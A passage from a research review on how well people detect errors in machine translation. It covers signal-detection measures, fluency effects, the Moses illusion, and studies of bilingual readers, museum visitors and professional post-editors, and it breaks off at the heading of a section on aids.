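Ki and colleagues asked for one verdict on each sentence. This suits the model, but it doesn't show why a participant flagged a sentence. A participant who distrusted "severa neumonía" and overlooked "críticos" would get full credit for detecting a bad translation, and so would one who flagged the sentence because it looked long.

Longer texts raise a more basic problem, because calculating the false-alarm rate requires counting everything a reader could have flagged wrongly. Suppose a translated leaflet has 20 sentences, three of which contain an error. A reader marks four places, two of which are real errors, so the detection rate is two in three. If the unit is the sentence, there are 17 correct ones and two false alarms, and d′ is 1.6. If the same leaflet is divided into 100 phrases, there are 97 correct ones, and d′ rises to 2.5 even though the reader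 marked the same places. A d′ for open-ended text therefore means little unless the researchers fix the units in advance, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* does by giving people a set number of true and unsupported statements. It also recommends scoring false alarms along with the errors people catch, since otherwise a person who flags everything gets a perfect score.

The model also assumes that each judgment is independent and that the cut-off stays fixed. In a real document, readers will probably become more suspicious after finding a serious mistake and may relax after ten clean pages. Benk and Miller saw cut-offs drift within only 20 trials in two of the groups that received recommendations.

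Gaube and colleagues note that signs of trouble in an AI system may appear only when someone looks at many outputs together. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year students. They classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system that was right 90% of the time in the first ten cases and wrong every time in the last ten. In those last cases, the physicians rejected the wrong advice 58% of the time. Yet only 12.5% of them reported afterwards that they had noticed the system getting worse, and only 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes. Because the last ten cases included no correct advice, they have no false-alarm rate, and we can't tell how much of the 58% came from recognising errors and how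 much from general doubt.

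## Why do wrong translations look right?

There are five main explanations for why people accept wrong translations. Two come from translation researchers, who proposed that readers take smooth writing as a sign of accuracy and that someone who reads only one of the languages often can't see the error. Two more come from psychology, where the explanations are that people expect output to be right because it usually has been and that they read for the gist. The fifth is that a translation can be bad because one wrong detail makes all of it unsafe, and the checker has to find that detail. All five could be true at once, but they apply to different readers and call for different remedies.

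### Smooth writing as a sign of accuracy

Readers who see only the translation, not the source text, can judge only how well it is written, and they may assume that a well-written translation is also accurate. If so, they would tend to trust smooth translations that are wrong and distrust clumsy ones that are accurate.

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested this in a survey of 89 adults in the United States. Respondents read five English translations of foreign news passages. They rated their trust in each translation and in the system, before and after seeing a human translation of the same passage. Everyone saw the same good translations in every position except the fourth. The fourth translation was also good for 29 people, smooth but wrong in meaning for 28, and clumsy but kept more of the meaning for 32.

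The clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though one more good translation restored it. The misleading translation lowered trust by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw no bad translations. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the opposite, because in an earlier experiment on face recognition, people lost the most trust when they accepted a computer's suggestion and then learned it was wrong.

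This result is stronger than the fluency explanation predicts, because respondents' trust in the misleading translation hadn't fallen even though they had the correct English in front of them when they gave their final ratings. They may have overlooked the disagreement between the two texts, or noticed it and not cared. The survey can't show which, because it tested whether people understood the machine translation but not the human one. It also used only one misleading passage, and respondents had nothing to lose by trusting it. Their strong reaction to the clumsy passage was partly reasonable, since it was less useful: half of the people who had understood all the other passages got its meaning wrong.

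In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) had 63 professional translators rate 1,976 passages from TED talks, machine-translated from Arabic, Farsi or Korean into English. The translators first saw only the English and rated its fluency and its believability, meaning how likely it seemed that the translation matched the original's meaning. They then saw the original and rated adequacy, meaning how well the translation actually matched it. Believability correlated more strongly with fluency (0.94) than with adequacy (0.73).

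Whether a translation is believable also depends on whether it makes sense. The translators found "we need a human body. we should eat it" fluent but not believable, and "there was a fire on 9 days ago" believable but not fluent. One talk mentioned *Sputnik*, a film whose negative survived a fire because it was stored downtown. A translation that began "spaghetti, the nigerian was in the middle of the city" would mislead nobody, but one that said "'putnik' was an interactive film" might mislead some readers.

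About 22% of the inadequate translations were believable, and the published percentages imply that about 83% of the adequate ones were too. Someone who accepted every believable translation and flagged the rest would therefore have judged 83% of the adequate ones and 78% of the inadequate ones correctly, a gap of only five points. That is much better than the English speakers did with Spanish in the experiment by Ki and colleagues, so believability was a fairly good guide to adequacy on this material. But Martindale and colleagues deliberately used systems that made many errors, and they counted a translation as adequate or believable if it scored above average, so roughly half the translations met each standard.

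Fluency becomes a worse guide as systems improve. If almost every translation reads well, a reader who relies on fluency will accept almost all of them, including the bad ones. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) found that readers could not reliably tell AI translations from human ones. They gave 15 keen readers excerpts of about 8,000 words from recent French, Polish and Japanese novels, each in a published English translation and in one by AI agents. After each excerpt, readers guessed whether a human or a machine had translated it. They were right 34 times out of 60, which is consistent with chance. Even after reading both versions of a book, they identified the machine's in only 17 of 30 comparisons. Some relied on theories about AI, such as that it uses a lot of dashes and avoids swearing.

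These readers did notice differences in quality. When they later compared the two versions side by side, they marked about 101 words per thousand as poor in the machine translations and 43 in the human ones. But in 28 of 30 comparisons, they assumed the version they preferred was the human one. The experiment didn't test whether people catch errors, since both human and machine translations can be accurate or wrong. It does show that clumsy wording is no longer a reliable sign of machine translation.

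Fluency can hardly explain the gap that Ki and colleagues found, because their participants knew too little Spanish to judge whether the translations were well written. At most, they could see that the text looked like Spanish. Fluency is much more likely to mislead the neighbour who receives the message than the person who sends it.

### Errors that one language does not show

A wrong translation often gives the reader no sign of the error. *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output* (Popović, 2020) measured how often this happens in English film and product reviews that Google, Bing and Amazon had translated into Croatian and Serbian. Native speakers first read only the translations and marked whatever they found hard to understand. About two weeks later, they compared the translations with the English and marked every change in meaning.

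| How readers had found the mistranslated words without the English | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully understandable | 588 | 30% |
| Slightly hard to understand | 490 | 25% |
| Impossible to understand | 885 | 45% |

A single mistranslated word was often enough to mislead readers. In one review, the ghost of a mummy became the ghost of somebody's mother, and in another, "extremely uncomfortable" became "extremely awkward". Nothing in either sentence would make a reader of Serbian or Croatian suspect the translation.

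Omissions were harder still to notice. Readers, who saw only the translation, could mark places where something seemed to be missing, but judging from Popović's percentages, they found only about one in nine of the real omissions this way. Nothing was missing from two-thirds of the places they marked. Words that readers could not understand were also a poor sign of error, since 35% of them were correct. Many of these were confusing only because of a mistake nearby.

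Misleading errors apparently aren't of a recognisable kind. The most common type, a word translated in the wrong sense, accounted for 24% of the mistranslations that readers understood without difficulty and 27% of those they could not understand at all, so telling people to watch for ambiguous words would not single out the misleading ones. The real detection rate may also be lower than measured, because the readers knew English well and could sometimes have guessed the original behind an odd phrase.

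In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Martindale and colleagues point out that the officers had not consulted an Arabic speaker first. They could not have learned what the man had written by reading the Hebrew more carefully.

Readers who know only the source language lack evidence for a different reason. They can't read the translation, so they can't see the error. If missing evidence is the main problem, more effort or motivation should help little, while information about what the translation means should help a lot.

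People can sometimes obtain that information, but they don't always try. In *Three Directions for the Design of Human-Centered Machine Translation*, Robertson, Deng and colleagues surveyed 119 frequent users in 2020, most of them in research or technology. Some translated the output back or compared several tools. Many preferred to ask a fluent speaker, but often none was available. One participant checked translations with a fluent speaker at work but not on social media. This person lacked evidence partly by choice, which was sensible if little was at stake.

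To get from "I see nothing wrong" to "this is safe", a person has to assume that translations are usually right or that a serious error would have been visible. Missing evidence doesn't explain why people accept a translation they can't judge, as many of the museum visitors did. In the COVID-19 experiment, participants could just as well have asked for a review.

### A default learned from good output

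The assumption that translations are usually right could come from experience. If a translation app has worked a hundred times, it is reasonable to accept its next output without reading it. The idea resembles Levine's account of lie detection, in which people believe others by default.

Smooth but misleading translations were rare in the material that Martindale and Carpuat used, making up 434 of 43,911 segments (about 1%) from systems in a 2016 translation competition. In their survey, people's trust rose as they saw more good translations, except for a dip at the third translation, which many respondents seem to have found confusing.

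Signal detection theory gives a way to check whether experience could produce the lean in the COVID-19 experiment. Suppose a reader believes that a share *p* of translations is bad and wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. In the bell-curve model, the best cut-off is

c = ln(β) / d′, where β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The participants had a d′ of 0.64 and a c of 0.30, which gives a β of about 1.2. If they considered missing a bad translation as serious as flagging a good one, they behaved as if 45% of the translations were bad, close to the true figure of 50%. If they had weighed the two mistakes equally but believed that only 10% were bad, their best c would have been 3.4, and they would have flagged almost nothing. The observed c would fit that belief only if they considered a miss about seven times as serious as a false alarm,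 which is plausible for health advice. The participants therefore either did not expect errors to be as rare as in everyday use, or largely offset that expectation with caution.

People's accounts of their own experience also suggest that they don't trust machine translations simply out of habit. In the survey by Robertson and colleagues, 93% of respondents said they had encountered poor translations. Of the 15 readers in the study by Ferstler and colleagues, 12 had expected the AI translations to be worse or easier to spot than they were.

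But rather than general trust, experience may teach people the mistaken belief that machine translation errors are easy to recognise. People remember the failures they could see, such as garbled idioms, and don't know about the errors they missed. This belief would make a person quick to reject nonsense and equally quick to accept "mild to critical" errors. It would probably be harder to correct than general trust, because every obvious error seems to confirm it.

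The existing data could provide a partial test. Participants in the COVID-19 experiment saw an aid after judging each sentence, so those with a useful aid could have learned that many of the translations were bad. If they had started out expecting good output, they should have flagged more translations later in the session. Because the sentences were in random order, early and late judgments could be compared, but Ki and colleagues report only averages over the whole session.

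### Reading for the gist

People also miss errors in their own language, even about facts they know. When someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises their study. Participants knew that some questions might be unanswerable, but they still answered 52% of the distorted ones as if nothing were wrong. When they judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, they missed 26.5% of the errors. The illusion disappeared when Nixon replaced Moses.

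The leading explanation is partial matching, in which a reader compares a sentence with what they remember and accepts it if enough of it fits. Moses fits well because he, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure with a story about water. This tolerance is useful because people rarely hear a fact in the exact words they learned it in. Linguists describe a similar idea, "good-enough" comprehension, in which readers interpret a sentence only as precisely as their purpose requires. Hsu and Kaiser note in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions* that researchers often attribute such illusions to top-down processing, where expectations shape how people understand a sentence.

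*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) comes closest to the translation task. In one experiment, students judged whether each question was distorted, without answering it. They correctly judged 89% of the undistorted questions and 62% of the distorted ones, counting only questions about facts that a later test showed they knew. These averages imply a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.5. The students were much better at finding errors than the English speakers judging Spanish, but the gap in accuracy between good and bad items was slightly larger, at 27 points. People can therefore judge good text more accurately than bad text even when they know the language and the facts.

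The same researchers tried several ways to improve detection. The next table shows how often students called a question unanswerable when they also had to answer the sound ones.

| Help given | Distorted questions caught | Sound questions wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 4% |
| Key word in capitals ("MOSES") | 62% | 9% |
| Unrelated question beforehand | 47% | 4% |
| Question about a distinguishing fact beforehand ("What sea did Moses part?") | 59% | 3% |

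The first two rows come from one experiment and the last two from another. Capital letters made students somewhat better at telling flawed questions from sound ones, but also more suspicious of the sound ones. Only asking about a distinguishing fact raised sensitivity without a significant change in bias. Kamas and colleagues conclude that people match a word's features, such as "biblical figure", and that stressing the whole word strengthens the misleading features as well as the useful ones.

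Laziness and politeness don't seem to be the main causes. Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four experiments with 914 people and offered "can't say" as an answer to every question. In the first, students still gave the tempting wrong answer to 49% of the distorted questions. Letting people win or lose money on their answers in later experiments reduced the illusion only slightly. Readers don't simply skip the wrong word, either. Kamas and colleagues describe earlier research in which people spent at least as long on that word when they missed the error as when they caught it.

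Ease of reading may affect how closely people check. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed questions in a clear or a difficult font. One question asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though in the story it was Noah. The difficult font cut the share of students who answered "two" from 88% to 53%. But it also cut the share who correctly named Switzerland as the country of cuckoo clocks and pocket knives from 88% to 53%. This looks like a shift towards caution, although none of the students called the Swiss question unanswerable; those who missed it named other countries or said they didn't know. The experiment had only 32 participants, and a second one with 60 found smaller differences in the same direction. If clumsy language works like a clumsy font, people would check a clumsy translation more closely and miss more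 errors in a smooth one. These results don't show that translations should be hard to read, because the difficult font reduced correct answers to the Swiss question as much as it reduced errors on the Moses question.

Partial matching predicts that people will miss translation errors close to the expected meaning and catch those far from it. A bilingual reader might pass over "severe" where the source has "moderate" but would stop at "delicious". The prediction applies to people who have the information they need to see the error, including readers of the translation who know the subject, and much less to an English speaker who can't read the Spanish source. In an example from *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017), people read that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, notice nothing, and later show that they know it is the Pacific. But a bilingual checker has the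 source on the page and need not rely on memory, so the illusion could be weaker in translation than in trivia.

Reading an error may even weaken the knowledge needed to catch it. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues report, people who had seen a question containing a wrong name later gave that name as the answer to a direct question 13.8% of the time, against about 3% for those who had not. A checker who reads the translation before the source could be at a similar disadvantage.

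### One wrong word is enough

A single error can make a translation bad. A checker can correctly accept a good translation just by finding nothing wrong, but to flag a bad one for the right reason, the checker has to find the error among many correct words. In the COVID-19 experiment, that usually meant finding one error in a sentence of about 30 words.

A simple model shows what this search involves. Suppose a reader considers each word separately and flags the translation if any word seems wrong. Let *f* be the chance of suspecting a correct word and *h* the chance of suspecting the wrong one. For a translation of *n* words with one error,

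false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

detection rate = 1 − (1 − *h*) × (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹.

For a 30-word sentence, the participants' rates of 27% and 51% give an *f* of about 1% and an *h* of about 34%. On this account, they were far more likely to suspect the wrong word than any given correct one. Their verdicts on whole sentences were much less accurate because each sentence gave them about 30 chances to raise a false alarm and only one to catch the error.

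This problem is worse in longer texts. If the participants had applied the same standard to ten sentences, they would have flagged about 95% of correct texts. To keep the false-alarm rate at 27%, they would have had to be ten times less likely to suspect each correct word. If their ability to tell right words from wrong ones stayed the same, they would have detected a single error in the ten sentences only about 35% of the time. Detection is more likely when a text contains several errors. With three in a 30-word sentence, the model gives a detection rate of about 78%.

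Real readers don't judge each word separately. Popović found that one odd word makes them suspicious of its neighbours, so the exact figures are only illustrations. But any checker with limited attention faces the same problem, including a professional who reads both languages. The Moses experiments support this idea indirectly. Kamas and colleagues describe a study in which people answered the gist of a question faster and more accurately than they checked its literal wording.

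As with invisible errors, whether a checker accepts a bad translation depends on what they conclude from finding no errors. Having to search doesn't by itself make people accept bad translations, because a checker who knows they may have missed something could flag every long text to be safe.

### Telling the explanations apart

Four of the explanations mainly account for low sensitivity (d′). Only the default learned from experience predicts a higher criterion (c) with no change in d′, though c can also rise when errors become harder to see. Fluency can affect both measures. When nearly all output reads well, fluency carries little information about accuracy, and a reader who relies on it will accept most of what they see.

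| Explanation | Main effect | Prediction that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth writing seems accurate | Lower d′, higher c | Clumsy wording in accurate translations raises false alarms among people who read the target language, but not among those who can't |
| The error is not visible | Lower d′ | Showing readers what the translation means raises detection; paying them more does not |
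| Good output is the norm | Higher c | People who have just seen many bad translations flag more of both kinds |
| People read for the gist | Lower d′ | Even bilinguals miss errors close to the right meaning more often than distant ones |
| One detail decides | Lower d′ | Detection rises with the number of errors and falls with the length of the text |

In the COVID-19 experiment, invisible errors were probably the main cause of the low sensitivity, since the participants could not understand most of the Spanish. Having to find one detail would have made the task harder. Fluency and reading for the gist can have played only a small part, though both matter more for people who read the translation. The lean towards accepting is harder to explain. A learned default is the obvious candidate, but the lean was small, and some of it may come from the choice of sentences.

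An experiment to separate the causes would need people who read only the source language, people who read only the target language, and bilinguals. All of them would judge the same translations, which would vary independently in accuracy, smoothness of wording, and the number and closeness of errors. Before the main task, half of each group would practise with feedback on translations of which 10% were bad, and the other half on translations of which 50% were bad. If experience sets the default, the first half should flag fewer good and fewer bad translations in the main task than the second half, with the same d′.

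Every condition would need good translations as well as bad ones. Kamas and colleagues suspect that some earlier researchers studying the Moses illusion mistook greater suspicion for better error detection because they had not included correct versions of the same sentences. The experiment would also need many more sentences than the ten of each kind that Ki and colleagues used. If difficulty varies between sentences as much as assumed earlier, with a standard deviation of 15 points, measuring the gap to within five points would take about 70 good and 70 bad translations. Researchers could give each participant a different selection, so nobody would have to judge them all.

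## Do language skills, expertise or practice close the gap?

People who know both languages well catch more translation errors than people who know only one, and in one simple task they judged wrong translations as accurately as correct ones. A little knowledge of the second language helps much less. Professional translators have the language skills that checking requires, yet in one experiment they failed to correct more than half of the serious errors that researchers had planted. They also change correct text, so part of their apparent expertise may be a greater readiness to make changes.

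### How much Spanish is enough?

In the museum experiment, Xiao and colleagues asked 452 visitors to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Each visitor matched four translated messages to pictures. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors. Visitors rated each translation as correct, unclear or problematic, and rated their confidence in the picture they chose. They then learned whether their choice was right.

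Each visitor saw only one of three types of error. Fluency errors made the English read badly but did not point to the wrong picture, as in "I looked at the children's bros in the library room". The other two types changed the meaning, either harmlessly or in a way that made the wrong picture look right. The same error could be harmless or harmful depending on the pictures. For example, "Había varias pantallas chicas" (there were several small screens) became "There were several girls in glasses". For some visitors, the right picture showed screens displaying women in glasses, so the error was harmless. For others, the right picture showed plain framed screens and the wrong one showed a girl in glasses.

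| Spanish, by the visitor's own account | Visitors | Errors they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | None |
| Some | 353 | Fluency errors only |
| High | 36 | All three types |

"Noticed" means that the group rated translations with that type of error significantly lower than correct ones. The middle row is the most reliable, because about 118 of these visitors saw each type of error. If knowing some Spanish had helped them much in noticing wrong meanings, the effect would probably have appeared in the ratings of a group that size.

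The choices of picture followed the same pattern. Misleading errors cut the odds of choosing the right picture to about a ninth of what they were with a correct translation, so someone who would have been right 90% of the time would have been right only about half the time. The drop in accuracy was significant for visitors with no Spanish or some Spanish, but not for those with high proficiency. Good Spanish therefore seems to have closed the gap in this task, although only about a dozen highly proficient visitors saw misleading errors, too few to rule out a modest gap.

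Visitors' confidence in their choices rose slightly with proficiency but did not vary significantly with the type of error, so those whom a translation had misled were about as sure as those who had read a correct one. After being misled, visitors more often reported comparing the Spanish with the English, which was sensible but did not help people who couldn't read the Spanish.

### Errors in plain English

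In the top row of the table, visitors without Spanish did not rate translations with fluency errors significantly lower than correct ones. This is puzzling, because no Spanish is needed to notice the error in a sentence like "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol". When Xiao and colleagues prepared the sentences, native English speakers had recognised the fluency errors from the English alone.

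The small sample may partly explain this, since only about 21 of these visitors saw fluency errors, and each saw two. But the highly proficient group was even smaller, and it still distinguished faulty translations from correct ones in its ratings.

The rating scale could also have hidden what people noticed. A visitor who knows no Spanish might call every translation "unclear", even after noticing that "aol" was odd. The English speakers who tested the sentences had an easier question, since they judged only how well the English read.

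A third possibility is that odd wording is weak evidence of a bad translation for someone who can't read the source. The museum has talking exhibits and a hidden door, so a message from a stranger might really mention a "sticky book". Readers who recognise "nota adhesiva" know that the message said "sticky note" and the software got it wrong, while others have to consider that the writer may have been odd, careless or joking. If this is right, knowing the source language helps people interpret even errors that are visible in the target language.

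The museum setting limits all these results. Visitors rated their own Spanish, nothing was at stake, and people who volunteer for an experiment at a language museum may examine translations more carefully than most. The faulty translations always came second and third, so it is hard to separate the effect of the faults from the effect of the order.

### Learning where a system fails

Four messages are too few for anyone to learn much about a translation system. In their French experiment, Han and colleagues gave people 16 passages, with a score after each, to test whether practice improves their judgment. People could accept each machine-translated sentence or pay for a professional translation.

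The scoring rewarded participants for locating the problem accurately. A correct answer from the computer program was worth 12 points if the participant had sent nothing for retranslation. In a four-sentence passage, sending one sentence reduced this to 9 points, sending two reduced it to 6, and sending all four reduced it to 0.

Under these rules, a person who accepted everything would have scored −6 in total, because of the six-point penalty in each of the 11 passages with a harmful mistake. If every passage had four sentences and no more than one harmful one, a person who sent two sentences at random each time would have scored about 30 and got the program to the right answer 66% of the time. A perfect player would have scored about 159. The participants averaged 45 points and got the program to the right answer 67.5% of the time, hardly more often than the random strategy. Only their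 scores suggest that they could tell harmful sentences from harmless ones.

| French | People | Right answers | Final score | Change in points per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13 | 64.4% | 38.5 | 0.00 |
| Intermediate | 18 | 68.1% | 40.5 | +0.20 |
| Fluent | 14 | 69.6% | 57.0 | +0.16 |

Fluent speakers ended up with only slightly more right answers than people with basic French, but they scored almost 50% more points because they lost fewer points on unnecessary retranslations. The comparison is a little circular, though, because the fluency groups were partly based on skill at judging translations. Han and colleagues started with people's ratings of their own French, then moved some people up or down according to how well they had judged the quality of other translations.

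Practice affected the three groups differently. Among people with basic French, accuracy rose by about 0.9 percentage points with each passage, but their scores stayed flat because they sent more and more sentences for retranslation to avoid the penalty. They apparently became more suspicious without getting better at finding the errors. The intermediate and fluent groups' scores rose with practice. By the end, the fitted trends put them at roughly 4 and 5 points per passage, compared with about 2 for the random strategy, so greater suspicion alone can't explain their improvement.

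Participants learned most readily from unnatural or incomplete English and from errors in which the system had misheard the French. They found it hardest to use the topic, although the system did worse on sports than on science. They handled errors in names and rare words fairly well from the start and improved little. The advantage of fluent speakers over people with basic French was largest for unnatural or incomplete translations, where they came about 2 points closer to the best possible score per passage. For names and rare words, the difference was about 0.6. Fluent speakers thus gained most on a class of error that is partly visible in the English, which fits the idea that knowing the source helps people decide what odd wording means. (It is only partial support, since a missing phrase often leaves no trace in the English.)

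A third of the participants worked without aids. Another third saw the software's transcript of the French, and the rest saw the translation with likely errors highlighted.

| Aid | Right answers | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

People shown highlights gave the most right answers but had the lowest score. They often sent off whatever was highlighted, including sentences that would have done no harm. Fluent speakers, across all three conditions, got almost the same share of answers right (69.6%) but scored 18 points higher. The share of right answers alone would not have shown this difference between following the highlights and knowing French. The highlights were also better than most users could expect, because the software that produced them had access to a correct English version.

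Transcripts helped people with intermediate French most, raising their average score from 30.0 to 56.7, perhaps because they could recognise a misheard word more easily in writing than by ear. Fluent speakers scored 71.0 without an aid and 54.2 with a transcript. Han and colleagues suggest that fluent speakers listened less when they had a transcript. Each of these averages comes from five or six people, so the fluent speakers' lower score with a transcript may well be due to chance.

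### What professionals miss

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 professional translators to correct machine translations, a task called post-editing, in conditions close to ordinary work. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, translated from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors among the 325 segments (mostly single sentences) of the main task.

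The six translators who worked without highlights had 78 chances in total to fix a planted error, and they fixed 44%. All six removed an addition, and five restored the title *The Last of Us*, which the researchers had replaced with a literal translation. Only three corrected a sentence in which "no significant differences were found" had become "significant differences were found". One noticed that two numbers had been swapped. Nobody fixed three of the four corrupted acronyms, and only one translator fixed the fourth.

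These translators could read both texts, so a lack of evidence can't explain the errors they left in. Swapped numbers and altered acronyms are easy to miss when reading for the gist, because they look much like the correct versions and barely disturb the sense of a sentence. The translators also had to search nearly 7,000 words of English and the corresponding translations, and most of the problems there were of other kinds.

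The professional translators had to find the actual error and repair it, whereas the English speakers in the experiment by Ki and colleagues, who flagged 51% of bad Spanish translations, could flag a sentence for any reason. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't show that professionals do worse.

The other 18 translators saw highlights and fixed 60 to 63% of the planted errors. Most of them still said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. They may have been partly right, because one group fixed a corrupted acronym more than half the time even though the highlights left it unmarked in both languages, while none of the translators working without highlights fixed it. This suggests that the translators in that group either became more careful overall or were better to begin with. In another group, the highlights missed the addition, and only half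 of the translators removed it. With six people in each group, both results could be due to chance, but the second is what one would expect if people trust unmarked text too much.

Professionals miss errors in human translations as well. Ciobanu, Ragni and Secară (2019), in *Speech Synthesis in the Translation Revision Process*, asked five professionals and six trainees to revise an English version of a French financial report. The translation had failed an agency's recruitment test, and the researchers added more mistakes, bringing the total to 33 in 265 words. Six of them worked in silence and corrected 48% of all errors but only 37% of those that affected accuracy. Their overall scores ranged from 30% to 70%.

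The other five could have the French read aloud by a synthetic voice. They corrected 60% of all errors and 66% of the accuracy errors. Four of them corrected at least 60% of the accuracy errors, compared with one of the six who worked in silence. Ciobanu and colleagues also tracked the eyes of two professionals, one from each group, and both looked at the English for more than twice as long as at the French. Hearing the French may help by drawing attention back to a text that revisers tend to neglect. However, the professional who heard it worked for 25 minutes and the other for about 16, so time could explain some of the difference between those two.

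Experience seems to teach people when to look at the source. *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing* (Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra, 2019) describes an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which 23 professionals and 15 students revised human translations with planted errors. The professionals corrected significantly more errors and worked faster. They spent extra time on the source only when the meaning was wrong, whereas the students did so for every kind of error, including those they could have corrected from the translation alone.

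Students can also make the opposite mistake. In an example from *What the Harm?* (2024), people corrected the gender of words in Italian machine translations. Students looked mainly at the Italian and left a poor translation of "overseeing", which professionals replaced. The students probably also knew less English, so the difference may reflect language skill more than experience.

Professionals appear to catch more errors in real work than in tests with planted errors. Vardaro and colleagues examined 902 segments that European Commission translators had post-edited into German and a second professional had then revised. The translators had changed 630 words that the researchers classed as mistranslations or wrong terms, and the revisers changed another 54. If the revisers caught all the remaining errors, the translators had found about 92% of the total. If the revisers caught only half,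 the translators had found about 85%. For some of the 54, the translator may have already changed the word once, or the revision may have been a matter of preference. Both estimates are far above the 44% for planted errors. The Commission has exceptionally high standards and its translators can look things up, but these records also omit errors that both people missed. Tests with planted errors avoid that problem, though researchers may choose errors that are harder to spot than usual.

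### Changes to good text

A translator who rewrites a correct sentence makes the editing equivalent of a false alarm. Vardaro and colleagues call this "hypercorrection" and call leaving an error in place "under-revision". Hypercorrection takes time and occasionally introduces a new error.

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, counted both kinds of mistake. They compared experts who worked in language technology with people who knew translation, using 24 abstracts from the field that three systems had translated from English into French. The researchers encouraged the experts to edit translations of their own publications. The study calls the other group "translators", though the group had only four members and included linguists and students.

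| | Subject experts | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors they changed | 285 of 353 (81%) | 227 of 358 (63%) |
| Errors they put right | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Errors they left alone | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| Changes to correct text | 132 | 75 |
| Changes that made correct text wrong | 33 | 26 |

The experts changed more of the errors and also more of the correct text. Three-quarters of their changes to correct text produced another acceptable version. An author who rewrites a sentence from their own abstract may just prefer different words. The translators may have followed the usual post-editing advice to change only what needs changing, or they may have lacked the technical knowledge to recognise a wrong term. The first explanation would mean they had a stricter cut-off for making changes, and the second that they were less sensitive to errors.

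Style accounts for many changes elsewhere as well. At the Commission, 71% of the word changes that revisers made to post-edited text concerned style or register, and only about 10% corrected mistranslations or terms. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), ten specialised translators edited a mixture of human and machine translations without knowing which was which, and they changed the professional human work almost as much as the machine output. Either the human translations contained about as many problems as the machine output, or the editors changed a lot of text that was already fine. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) reports instead that editors changed human translations less than machine ones, and suggests that familiar wording may make errors in human work easier to overlook.

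The amount of editing is a poor guide to how many errors remain. In the study by Sarti and colleagues, other professionals marked the errors in a sample of 148 segments before and after editing. The next table gives the average number of errors left by three translators in each condition. The counts include style errors and any errors introduced during editing.

| Highlights | Italian: text changed | Italian: errors left | Dutch: text changed | Dutch: errors left |
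|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited machine translation | | 150 | | 134 |
| None | 5% | 98 | 14% | 101 |
| From three earlier human editors | 12% | 44 | 10% | 120 |
| From the translation model's own uncertainty | 13% | 119 | 11% | 84 |
| From software trained to find errors | 16% | 99 | 9% | 134 |

Without highlights, the Dutch translators changed almost three times as much text as the Italian ones and left about the same number of errors. Among the Italian translators, those given highlights from trained software changed three times as much text as those given none, and also left about the same number of errors. Only the highlights based on human editors coincided with a large improvement, and only in Italian. Differences between individual translators could account for some of this, but changing more text did not by itself remove more errors.

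### Sensitivity, cut-off or both?

The counts from Minder and colleagues allow a rough estimate of both measures. The subject experts detected 81% of the errors and the translators 63%. The false-alarm rates depend on how finely one divides the text, as with the translated leaflet. The machine translations contained about 4,200 words, so a reasonable range for the number of correct units is 1,000 if one counts phrases to 4,000 if one counts words.

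With 1,000 correct phrases, the false-alarm rate is 13.2% for the experts and 7.5% for the translators. This gives the experts a d′ of 1.99 and a c of 0.12, and the translators a d′ of 1.78 and a c of 0.55. With 4,000 correct words, all four values rise, but the experts' d′ stays 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the translators' and their c stays about 0.4 lower.

By this count, the experts found more errors mainly because they were more willing to make changes, and less because they were better at telling right from wrong. But the count treats every harmless rewording as a false alarm. If only changes that made correct text wrong count as false alarms, the difference in d′ grows to about 0.4 and the difference in c shrinks to about 0.3. Subject knowledge therefore seems to have come with both greater sensitivity and a lower cut-off, in proportions that depend on which changes count as false alarms.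 The experts had also often written the texts themselves, an advantage that a physician checking a stranger's discharge instructions would not have.

Knowing the source language seems to make people better at telling good translations from bad, rather than just more suspicious. Highly proficient museum visitors gave lower ratings specifically to faulty translations, and fluent French speakers got slightly more answers right while paying for fewer retranslations. Greater suspicion could not explain either result. Practice made people who didn't know the language more suspicious but hardly more accurate at telling good translations from bad, at least over 16 passages.

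The gap remains among people who can read both texts. If the text is counted as 1,000 correct phrases, the translators in the French study left 92% of correct text alone but changed only 63% of the errors, a gap of 29 points. The subject experts' gap was 6 points. Dividing the text into smaller pieces widens these gaps to about 35 and 16 points. Although the experts had the smaller gap, they made 57 more changes to correct text than the translators did.

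## Which aids help people catch bad translations?

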